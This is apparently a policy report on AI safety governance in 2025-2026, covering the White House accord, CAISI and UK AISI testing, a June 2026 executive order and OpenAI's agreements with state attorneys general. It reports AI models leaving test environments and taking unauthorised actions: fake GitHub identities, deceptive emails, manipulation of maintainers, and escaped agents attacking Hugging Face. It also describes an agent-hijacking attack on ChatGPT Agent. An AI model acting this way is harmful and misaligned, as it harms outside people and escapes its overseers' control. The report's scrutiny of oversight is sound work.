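Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests were often too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The revised policy promised regular public reports on risk. Anthropic still said it would delay development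 if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Critics thought Anthropic had given up its most important promise just as it began to matter. Chris Painter of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that would cause alarm. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety cited the change when it organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

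Anthropic's reasoning resembles the competition argument for uniform rules. If the reasoning is sincere, a unilateral promise to pause is least likely to hold under strong competition, and only a duty on all the competitors would work. If it is an excuse, outsiders still had no way to stop the change. The episode does support publishing such promises, because anyone could compare the old and new policies and see what Anthropic had removed.

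### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed a series of security incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

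The accord's text fits on one page. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report that quotes much of it, lists four layers of controls and audits that each company must put in place:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
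2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump also signed. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

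Zuckerberg, one of the signers, had largely written the terms. He came up with the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, discussed it with Huang, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) relays this account from Semafor and Politico, which cited several people familiar with the talks. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Companies know which controls are practical, so industry drafting isn't necessarily bad. But George Stigler warned about industries shaping their own rules, and the public had no chance to comment on this draft.

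Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign, so the pledge does not apply to them despite their size. Both companies had signed the 2023 pledge and were among its six highest scorers.

The accord sets no penalties, and at first it had no timeline. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had previously promised to. That makes it hard to credit the accord with those steps, much as the timing of signatures complicates the 2023 scores. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said the accord was an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist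 at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

The signers and the White House only partly agreed on whether the accord had finished the job. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", whereas the Trump adviser David Sacks treated the job as finished. Zuckerberg also described the accord as a start. Trump promised on the day of the signing that the government would not limit AI development, and a bill on AI stalled in the Senate. A one-page text without dates or penalties is roughly what Segerson and Miceli's model predicts when a mandate is unlikely.

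### Dates for the promises

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, follows up on the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord, and Michael is building a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. The task force's leaders warned companies that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

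On 3 December the task force met the six signers and agreed dates with them. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) sets out the list the White House published.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
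| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check compliance with the accord |

The dates make the accord easier to check. On 1 January a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. But the companies have committed more to starting things than to finishing them. They must hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for completing any work. The statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, is weakest on the board committee, which the companies only "will aim to" convene.

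Other gaps concern the audit itself. The accord has no test of auditors' independence and no common standard for them to apply. Each company chooses its own auditor and sets its own "minimum internal standards". Reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers involves publishing them. Financial auditing in the United States also has internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but federal law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, and a public body inspects the auditors and can punish them. The accord's auditors may become the informed outsiders that King and Lenox wanted, but they will have no power to impose sanctions.

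The November election may have helped produce the deadlines. Democrats won both houses of Congress, which made legislation more likely, and the companies agreed to the deadlines a month later. But the task force had been working on the accord since October, so it might have asked for deadlines whoever won.

### When a broken promise breaks the law

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business conduct. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a company deceives if it makes a material statement or omission, meaning one likely to affect what a consumer does, that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The law doesn't require a company to make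 a safety promise, but a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may be breaking the law.

The FTC built much of American privacy enforcement this way. Federal law did not require most companies to have a privacy policy, but once they published one, the FTC could sue them for ignoring it. The FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and settled the case in 2012 with an order that turned those voluntary promises into a legal duty for that one company. The large penalty came only after Facebook violated the order, when it agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion.

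The FTC already applies deception law to AI products. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen cases since 2024 over misleading claims about AI. The latest is against three marketing companies that sold a supposedly AI-powered "Active Listening" tool. In seven of the last eight cases, the customers were other businesses. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement, still open to change, confirming that AI products are not exempt from Section 5.

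That summer the FTC opened an investigation of frontier developers. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in October and was seeking documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC can compel companies to hand over evidence that they could keep private under a joint pledge, so the investigation may reveal more about safety practices than the 2023 scoring study could. The FTC has not yet established that anyone deceived consumers.

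The accord's promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December would be easier to enforce than its promise of "robust" internal controls. Hiring an auditor is a matter of fact, while robustness is largely a matter of opinion, and courts tend to assume that no reasonable customer relies on a company's vague praise of its own product. Missing a target is also not automatically deceptive, since the company may have meant to meet it. The FTC's case would be stronger if the company never intended to keep the promise, or kept advertising a safeguard after dropping it. The agency would also have to argue that the promise mattered to customers, which is easier for a claim about children's safety than for one about a board committee.

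Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. The FTC's chairman, Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*) and attended the December meeting that set the deadlines. Knowing exactly what the companies promised would help him notice a breach. But he can now both negotiate a company's promises and decide whether to investigate it for breaking them, and a company under investigation may find it hard to refuse a request from the task force. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed security incidents, which is a risk-related reason to investigate them, so the subpoenas alone are not evidence of favouritism.

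WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, tells companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The advice is relevant to a company about to sell shares. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors that the company's technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The accord, which Anthropic signed a day after Reuters reported on the prospectus, promises controls that will give the public confidence in the technology. Both statements can be true, but a lawyer would want to check that they are consistent.

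A company can follow WilmerHale's advice by keeping its promises, but also by promising less or using vaguer words. Companies that make specific public commitments face the greatest risk under deception law. Microsoft and Amazon, which stayed out of the accord, made no promise under it that the FTC could enforce.

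## Government testing agreements with individual developers

The September accord relies on auditors whom the companies choose. Testing agreements let government evaluators examine a model directly, so they can learn far more than they could from anything a developer publishes. But the company and the government usually keep the results private.

### From two agreements to five

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small body inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described them as the first agreements of their kind between the US government and industry. According to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), the institute would get access to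 major new models before and after their release, and would work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks. MeriTalk reported that it also planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memoranda were not legally binding.

The Trump administration kept these agreements but rewrote them. It renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says officials renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but it does not list the terms that changed. The emphasis moved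 from safety research in the 2024 announcement to national security in the 2026 one, but outsiders can't tell whether, for example, the joint work on reducing risks survived.

CAISI announced the three new agreements within weeks of Anthropic's announcement about Mythos. The talks may have begun earlier, so Mythos may not be the reason for the agreements. By May, five of the leading developers had agreed to government testing, although Congress had not passed a law requiring any of them to accept it.

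### What an agreement provides

The developer gives CAISI access to a model before its public release, while there is still time to fix a problem or delay the launch. CAISI can also test the model after release, when the developer may have changed it.

Developers often give government evaluators a version of the model with some or all of its safeguards removed. An evaluator who tests only the released version may find that it refuses to write malicious software, but won't learn how effective that software would have been. The model's underlying ability matters because some users find ways around refusals, and anyone who stole the model's weights could remove the safeguards. A version without safeguards is also dangerous to share, which is one reason developers may be more willing to give it to a government than to a university.

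CAISI can do some of the testing in classified settings. Government scientists can use knowledge about weapons that they can't share with a company to judge whether a model's answers would help an attacker. Evaluators from other agencies can also take part, and they give feedback through TRAINS, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes.

When CAISI shares its findings, the developer decides what to do about them. NIST describes the resulting changes as "voluntary product improvements". Nothing in NIST's announcement lets CAISI block a release or requires it to publish its findings.

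| Stage | What officials have made public | What they have not |
|---|---|---|
| Access | CAISI tests models before and after release | How long before release, and whether the developer must submit every major model |
| Reduced safeguards | Developers "frequently" supply such versions | Which developers, which models and which safeguards |
| Classified testing | The agreements allow it | The tests and their results |
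| Feedback | Evaluators from several agencies contribute | What they found in most cases, and whether the developer fixed it |
| Publication | CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | A list of the models, and any rule on when CAISI must publish |

The announcements only summarise the agreements, so they show that the five developers accepted the same general kind of testing but not whether they accepted the same terms. One company might give CAISI a month to test a model while another gives it three days. Such a difference would raise concerns about favouritism as well as safety, since a shorter review is a commercial advantage. NIST said it had drafted the agreements to be flexible so that CAISI could respond quickly to new advances. Flexibility is a strength in a field that changes every few months, but it also makes it harder to know what a developer has promised.

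### What access has revealed

The best public evidence that this kind of access makes products safer comes from the summer of 2025. NIST (2025) reported that CAISI, working with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found security problems in systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both companies described the resulting improvements in blog posts.

OpenAI's post gives the most detail about ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in it that could have let an attacker take over the computer session and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI's engineers at first thought their other defences made the flaws useless. CAISI then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI agent itself, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business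 day. Over the same period, UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

An audit of OpenAI's paperwork would probably not have found the ChatGPT Agent flaws. The evaluators needed early access, skill in both ordinary hacking and attacks on AI models, and a working relationship with the engineers. But the public knows about the case because OpenAI chose to describe it, and companies have much more reason to publicise a problem they fixed in a day than a warning they ignored.

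UK AISI also relies on voluntary access. In 2025 the British government published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which are not legally binding and contain little detail about testing. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden describe the British arrangement as "a more institutionalized government role" than the American one. UK AISI also has about eight times the budget of CAISI, which gets $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

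The British institute said in 2024 that it would publish selected results and hold back sensitive ones. But it has published findings that embarrassed both the developers and itself. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes the institute's account of cybersecurity tests in July 2026, during which two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails, and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software projects.

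UK AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off important safeguards, so the tests don't show how often the released products would do the same. The institute counted the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours rather than separate incidents. Its researchers did not fully understand why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets. The institute is now building network controls and live monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier.

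These tests revealed that a model would deceive strangers while trying to complete a task, which its developer might not have volunteered. They also showed that government testing can cause harm. Because UK AISI published an account of the episode, other evaluators can avoid the same mistake, and outsiders can ask whether the new controls work. If CAISI had a similar accident in a classified test, the public might never hear of it.

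### The order of June 2026

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 created a second route to early access. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version because of concerns that it would hurt American competitiveness, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Section 3 of the final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four main steps:

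1. Agencies develop secret benchmarks, which are standard tests, to measure how good a model is at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for a decision while the model is still under development.
3. The developer gives the government access to the covered model for up to 30 days, under terms that protect its security and trade secrets.
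4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who get the model early. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners, not to the public. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have exclusive access, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

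Keeping the benchmarks secret makes sense because developers who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed test of hacking ability might teach people how to hack. But with a secret threshold, a company has to ask whether the framework applies to its model, and it would struggle to show that the NSA had treated a competitor's similar model differently. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to officials.

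The order does not mention CAISI, although a month earlier the Commerce Department had described it as industry's main government contact for testing. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security in charge, and gives NIST, CAISI's parent body, only a consulting role. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but its work includes breaking into foreign computer systems, so it may want a powerful hacking model for reasons other than public safety.

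The order stops officials from using Section 3 as authority to require a licence, preclearance or permit for a new model, but it does not ban mandatory licensing altogether, because another clause preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. A developer who thought officials had made the voluntary process compulsory therefore could not sue on the basis of the order alone, although it might have a claim under another law.

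### The framework that only some companies have read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft.

Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about the next day's White House briefings for invited companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of everyone who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, and no single office would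 be responsible for it.

The framework would also restrict employees' access during the review. Nolan interprets this as a limit on the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework addresses a risk that many AI governance proposals have missed. A company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in one of the summer's hacking incidents. However, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Testing so late lets officials examine nearly the same model the public will get, but it leaves less time to fix problems, and the developer's staff may already have been using the model for a long time.

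The framework exempts open models, but Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering whether to include them. Nolan found that companies working with open models were unsure whether they could submit one voluntarily. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models because the government appeared to have approved them. Semafor also reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. In that case, secrecy would make the framework less effective as well as less fair.

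The executive order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. An unnamed official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records, to ask four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. One agency replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. It quoted the official's remark in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) and argued that officials could not easily justify withholding an unclassified document that they had already shown to private companies.

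The White House framework was still secret on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Days later the government gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records with nearly all of the content blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except the names of two officials involved in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, in a letter described in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. That refusal is the latest public development, and the White House has not released the framework.

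### Who CAISI answers to

CAISI's independence has also come into question. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 12 October 2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

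CAISI was already unstable. The administration hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has run the centre as acting director. The centre also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said in a general statement that Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers, and would keep the United States in the lead.

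CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary works for the president, so it never had the independence of a court or central bank. The May agreements openly followed the secretary's directives. The reported change may therefore make less difference than the word "independence" suggests. But informal reporting leaves few records, so if a White House office asked the centre to delay or soften a finding, Congress would struggle to find out who had asked. The risk is greater because the White House negotiates with the same developers over their promises and releases. It could use an unfavourable test result as leverage in those talks, or a favourable one to defend a deal.

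None of this shows that anyone has changed a result. The claim about informal reporting rests on two anonymous sources, although the plan to move senior staff gives it some support. Regular publication would be the simplest way to reassure the critics, because they could then see any sudden change in CAISI's methods or conclusions.

### Technical depth and public proof

Testing agreements do one part of verification well by letting skilled outsiders examine the model directly, sometimes with its safeguards removed. These testers can find problems that the company's own engineers missed or dismissed. None of the joint pledges on its own produced anything comparable to the ChatGPT Agent findings.

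The agreements give the public little information about individual tests. People usually have to rely on the developer or the government to tell them whether CAISI tested a particular model. Even then, "tested" could mean a month of expert attacks or an afternoon of automated questions. The figure of more than 40 evaluations doesn't show how many found a serious problem, or how many of those problems remained when the model was released.

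Supporters of confidentiality can reply that developers might share less with an evaluator who planned to publish their weaknesses, and that attackers could use the published details. These are strong reasons to withhold an unfixed flaw or a classified test question. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the name of a released model, the dates of its test or the general areas that evaluators covered, none of which would help an attacker much. UK AISI's report on its July tests named the models and described their behaviour, and there is no sign that developers stopped cooperating because of it.

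CAISI's record also suggests that secrecy is partly a choice. In 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the evaluations with its British counterpart. The agreements therefore allowed some publication at that time. The renegotiated terms may be stricter, but nobody outside the government and the companies can check.

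### Refusing access or releasing early

A developer that refused to give CAISI a model would probably face no direct legal penalty. The 2024 memoranda were not binding, the announcement of the 2026 agreements mentioned no sanctions, and the executive order contains no penalties. A company that took part in the framework and then released its model on the tenth day of the review would not violate the order. It might break a confidentiality or security contract signed with the government, but the terms of any such contract are not public.

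Leading companies agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 that governments should be able to test their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported, citing people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta had not given the British institute access to their upcoming models before launch. The institute had no power to demand access, and neither company was penalised. OpenAI's later cooperation shows that voluntary access can improve with time, but the government had to wait until the company was ready.

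American companies that stay out of the framework may face indirect penalties. Levi and colleagues warn that they could be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or selection as trusted partners. Morrison Foerster describes the same incentive more positively, telling clients that early engagement may build credibility with national security agencies and give them a chance to shape the network of trusted partners. A person familiar with the talks told Axios (*AI+ Government*, 2026) that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". These pressures are weaker for a company that sells little to the government, and they have almost no effect on a Chinese developer.

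The export controls imposed on two Anthropic models ten days after the executive order gave developers another reason to cooperate. But the threat of such controls can also make developers less candid, because CAISI and the bureau that issued them both belong to the Commerce Department. A developer that shows CAISI a dangerous ability may worry that the information will reach the people who can restrict the model. The order calls for limits on how the government may use what it learns, which could reduce that fear. Because the framework is secret, a company that officials did not brief can't find out before asking to take part whether those limits would protect it.

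## OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general

OpenAI could have refused CAISI's tests at little legal risk, but it could not ignore the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It wanted to reorganise in 2025 so it could raise more money, and needed both not to object. They let the plan proceed only after OpenAI accepted about twenty commitments, several on safety.

### Where the leverage came from

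OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, registered in Delaware and based in California. In 2019 it launched a commercial subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit stayed in control and investors' profits were capped. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, any profit above 100 times an investor's original stake would have gone to the nonprofit.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have given up control and turned to charity work in areas such as health care and education.

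Charity law gave California and Delaware a say in OpenAI's recapitalization. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state, including those registered elsewhere. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits registered there. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, so its beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings opened a review in October 2024, hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with Bonta's office. After pressure from both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

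In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) described "intense competition from for-profit companies". A court fight with two states could have delayed OpenAI considerably in that competition, and the attorneys general could have started one without a new law. In the terms of Segerson and Miceli's model, the bargain was backed by a credible threat of costly action.

### What OpenAI conceded

The restructured OpenAI consists mainly of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which builds and sells the models. The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025. Delaware's attorney general announced a Statement of No Objection the next day, with nearly the same conditions.

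The most important concession is that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. On other subjects, such as lobbying, they can balance the two.

The foundation also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company develops and releases models. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors get. By comparison, the signers of the September 2026 accord have promised only to try to convene independent board members.

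| Commitment | Who can check it | What is public | What can happen after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors put the mission first on safety and security | The attorneys general, if they can get the board's records | The rule, but not the board's discussions | Either state can go to court, but it would need evidence of the directors' reasons |
| The safety committee can halt a release | The committee and the attorneys general | The power, but not the contract behind it or most decisions | The foundation could enforce its contract, or a state could sue |
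| The foundation gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for itself | The attorneys general | The duty, but not necessarily the notices | A state could ask a court to stop or undo the change |
| Foundation directors are available to meet officials twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter | The attorneys general | Nothing about dates or content | A state could ask a court to enforce the promise |
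| The company reports on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | Anyone | The whole report | A state could sue, and anyone can complain |

The California memorandum is binding, unlike the 2024 testing memoranda. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. However, it sets no fines, and its terms apply only to the parties, so a rival or a member of the public probably couldn't sue to enforce it.

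Both attorneys general also keep their ordinary powers over charities. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that they could intervene if the safety committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. Notice of a governance change gives them three weeks to prepare a challenge, though not a veto, and California can hire experts at the foundation's expense.

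Some of the commitments are weak even though the agreement is binding. OpenAI must "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers, which almost any measure would satisfy. The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain points out that this promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

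In its agreement with California, OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in the state, a term unrelated to safety or charity. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists this among the main concessions, and the memorandum also mentions the thousands of jobs and the tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California. There is no evidence that Bonta accepted weaker safety terms in exchange. But an official who can bargain over anything can ask for jobs as well as safeguards, much as Trump asked Nvidia for a share of its sales, and outsiders can't see what the official gave up for each concession.

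### A critic's review of the first year

Not For Private Gain is a campaign group that opposed the restructuring and still calls it a major loss for the public. In September 2026 the group, whose reviewers work at two advocacy organisations, went through the commitments one by one. Not For Private Gain (2026) put them into these categories:

| Verdict | Number of commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
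| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain, or not yet due | 3 |

Even this hostile reviewer found no commitment that OpenAI had definitely broken, but it could confirm compliance with only five. For most of the eight in the "presumed" group, it had no sign of a breach and little evidence either way. For example, nobody outside knows how often the meetings with officials happen. Outsiders could draw up the checklist because the agreement was published, but OpenAI and the two states hold most of the information needed to complete it.

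The best evidence that the safety committee has an effect is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and had met no pushback. This is better evidence than any of the joint pledges has produced, because delaying a model costs a developer money. But Kolter didn't give the reasons for the delays or say how long they lasted, and the public might not have heard of them without the trial.

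The main concern in the review is that the committee lacks the means to use its power. Its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a grantmaking organisation.

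The two boards also have nearly the same members. A director on both must put the mission first when acting for the foundation, but must weigh profits too when acting for the company on most other matters. The agreements required a second director who serves only on the foundation's board, and the review criticized OpenAI for not having named one. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, several weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from October, acknowledges that this met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum, because nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

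Christiano also joined the safety committee. His appointment matters because he had publicly warned that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch story, adds that OpenAI did not answer a question about Kolter's view of its recent safety incidents.

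In a 2025 statement quoted by Transformer, OpenAI said the negotiations gave it "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". It went beyond the agreements in one respect in November 2026, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Neither state's terms require outside experts to examine the models. This is a serious gap, because directors can hardly judge risks that the company's own tests miss.

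The first annual report would help settle some of these questions. OpenAI had not published one when the review came out, and none seems to have appeared since. The memorandum doesn't set a date for it, so OpenAI could argue that it isn't late, although the restructuring was more than a year ago. Anthropic, which owed no such report to an attorney general, has already published its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) and plans to publish one every year.

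### The attack on Hugging Face

The hardest test of the agreements came in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of experimental models. AI agents running on those models escaped onto the internet. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days.

OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent this. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI patched before resuming the tests three days later. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

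The review cites the attack as a reason to doubt that OpenAI was putting its mission first. The doubt is fair, but it would be hard to build a legal case on it. Carelessness can lead to the same decisions as greed. The duty also concerns only what directors consider, and staff may have made the decision to resume testing. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings, although it has said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

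The power to halt a release was also of little use here, because the models caused the damage before OpenAI released them. The committee's authority does cover development, so it could have demanded better isolation or monitoring, but only if it had known about the problem.

Bonta opened an investigation and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report. Although the memorandum already entitled his office to timely information about OpenAI's operations, he served a subpoena at the end of September, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

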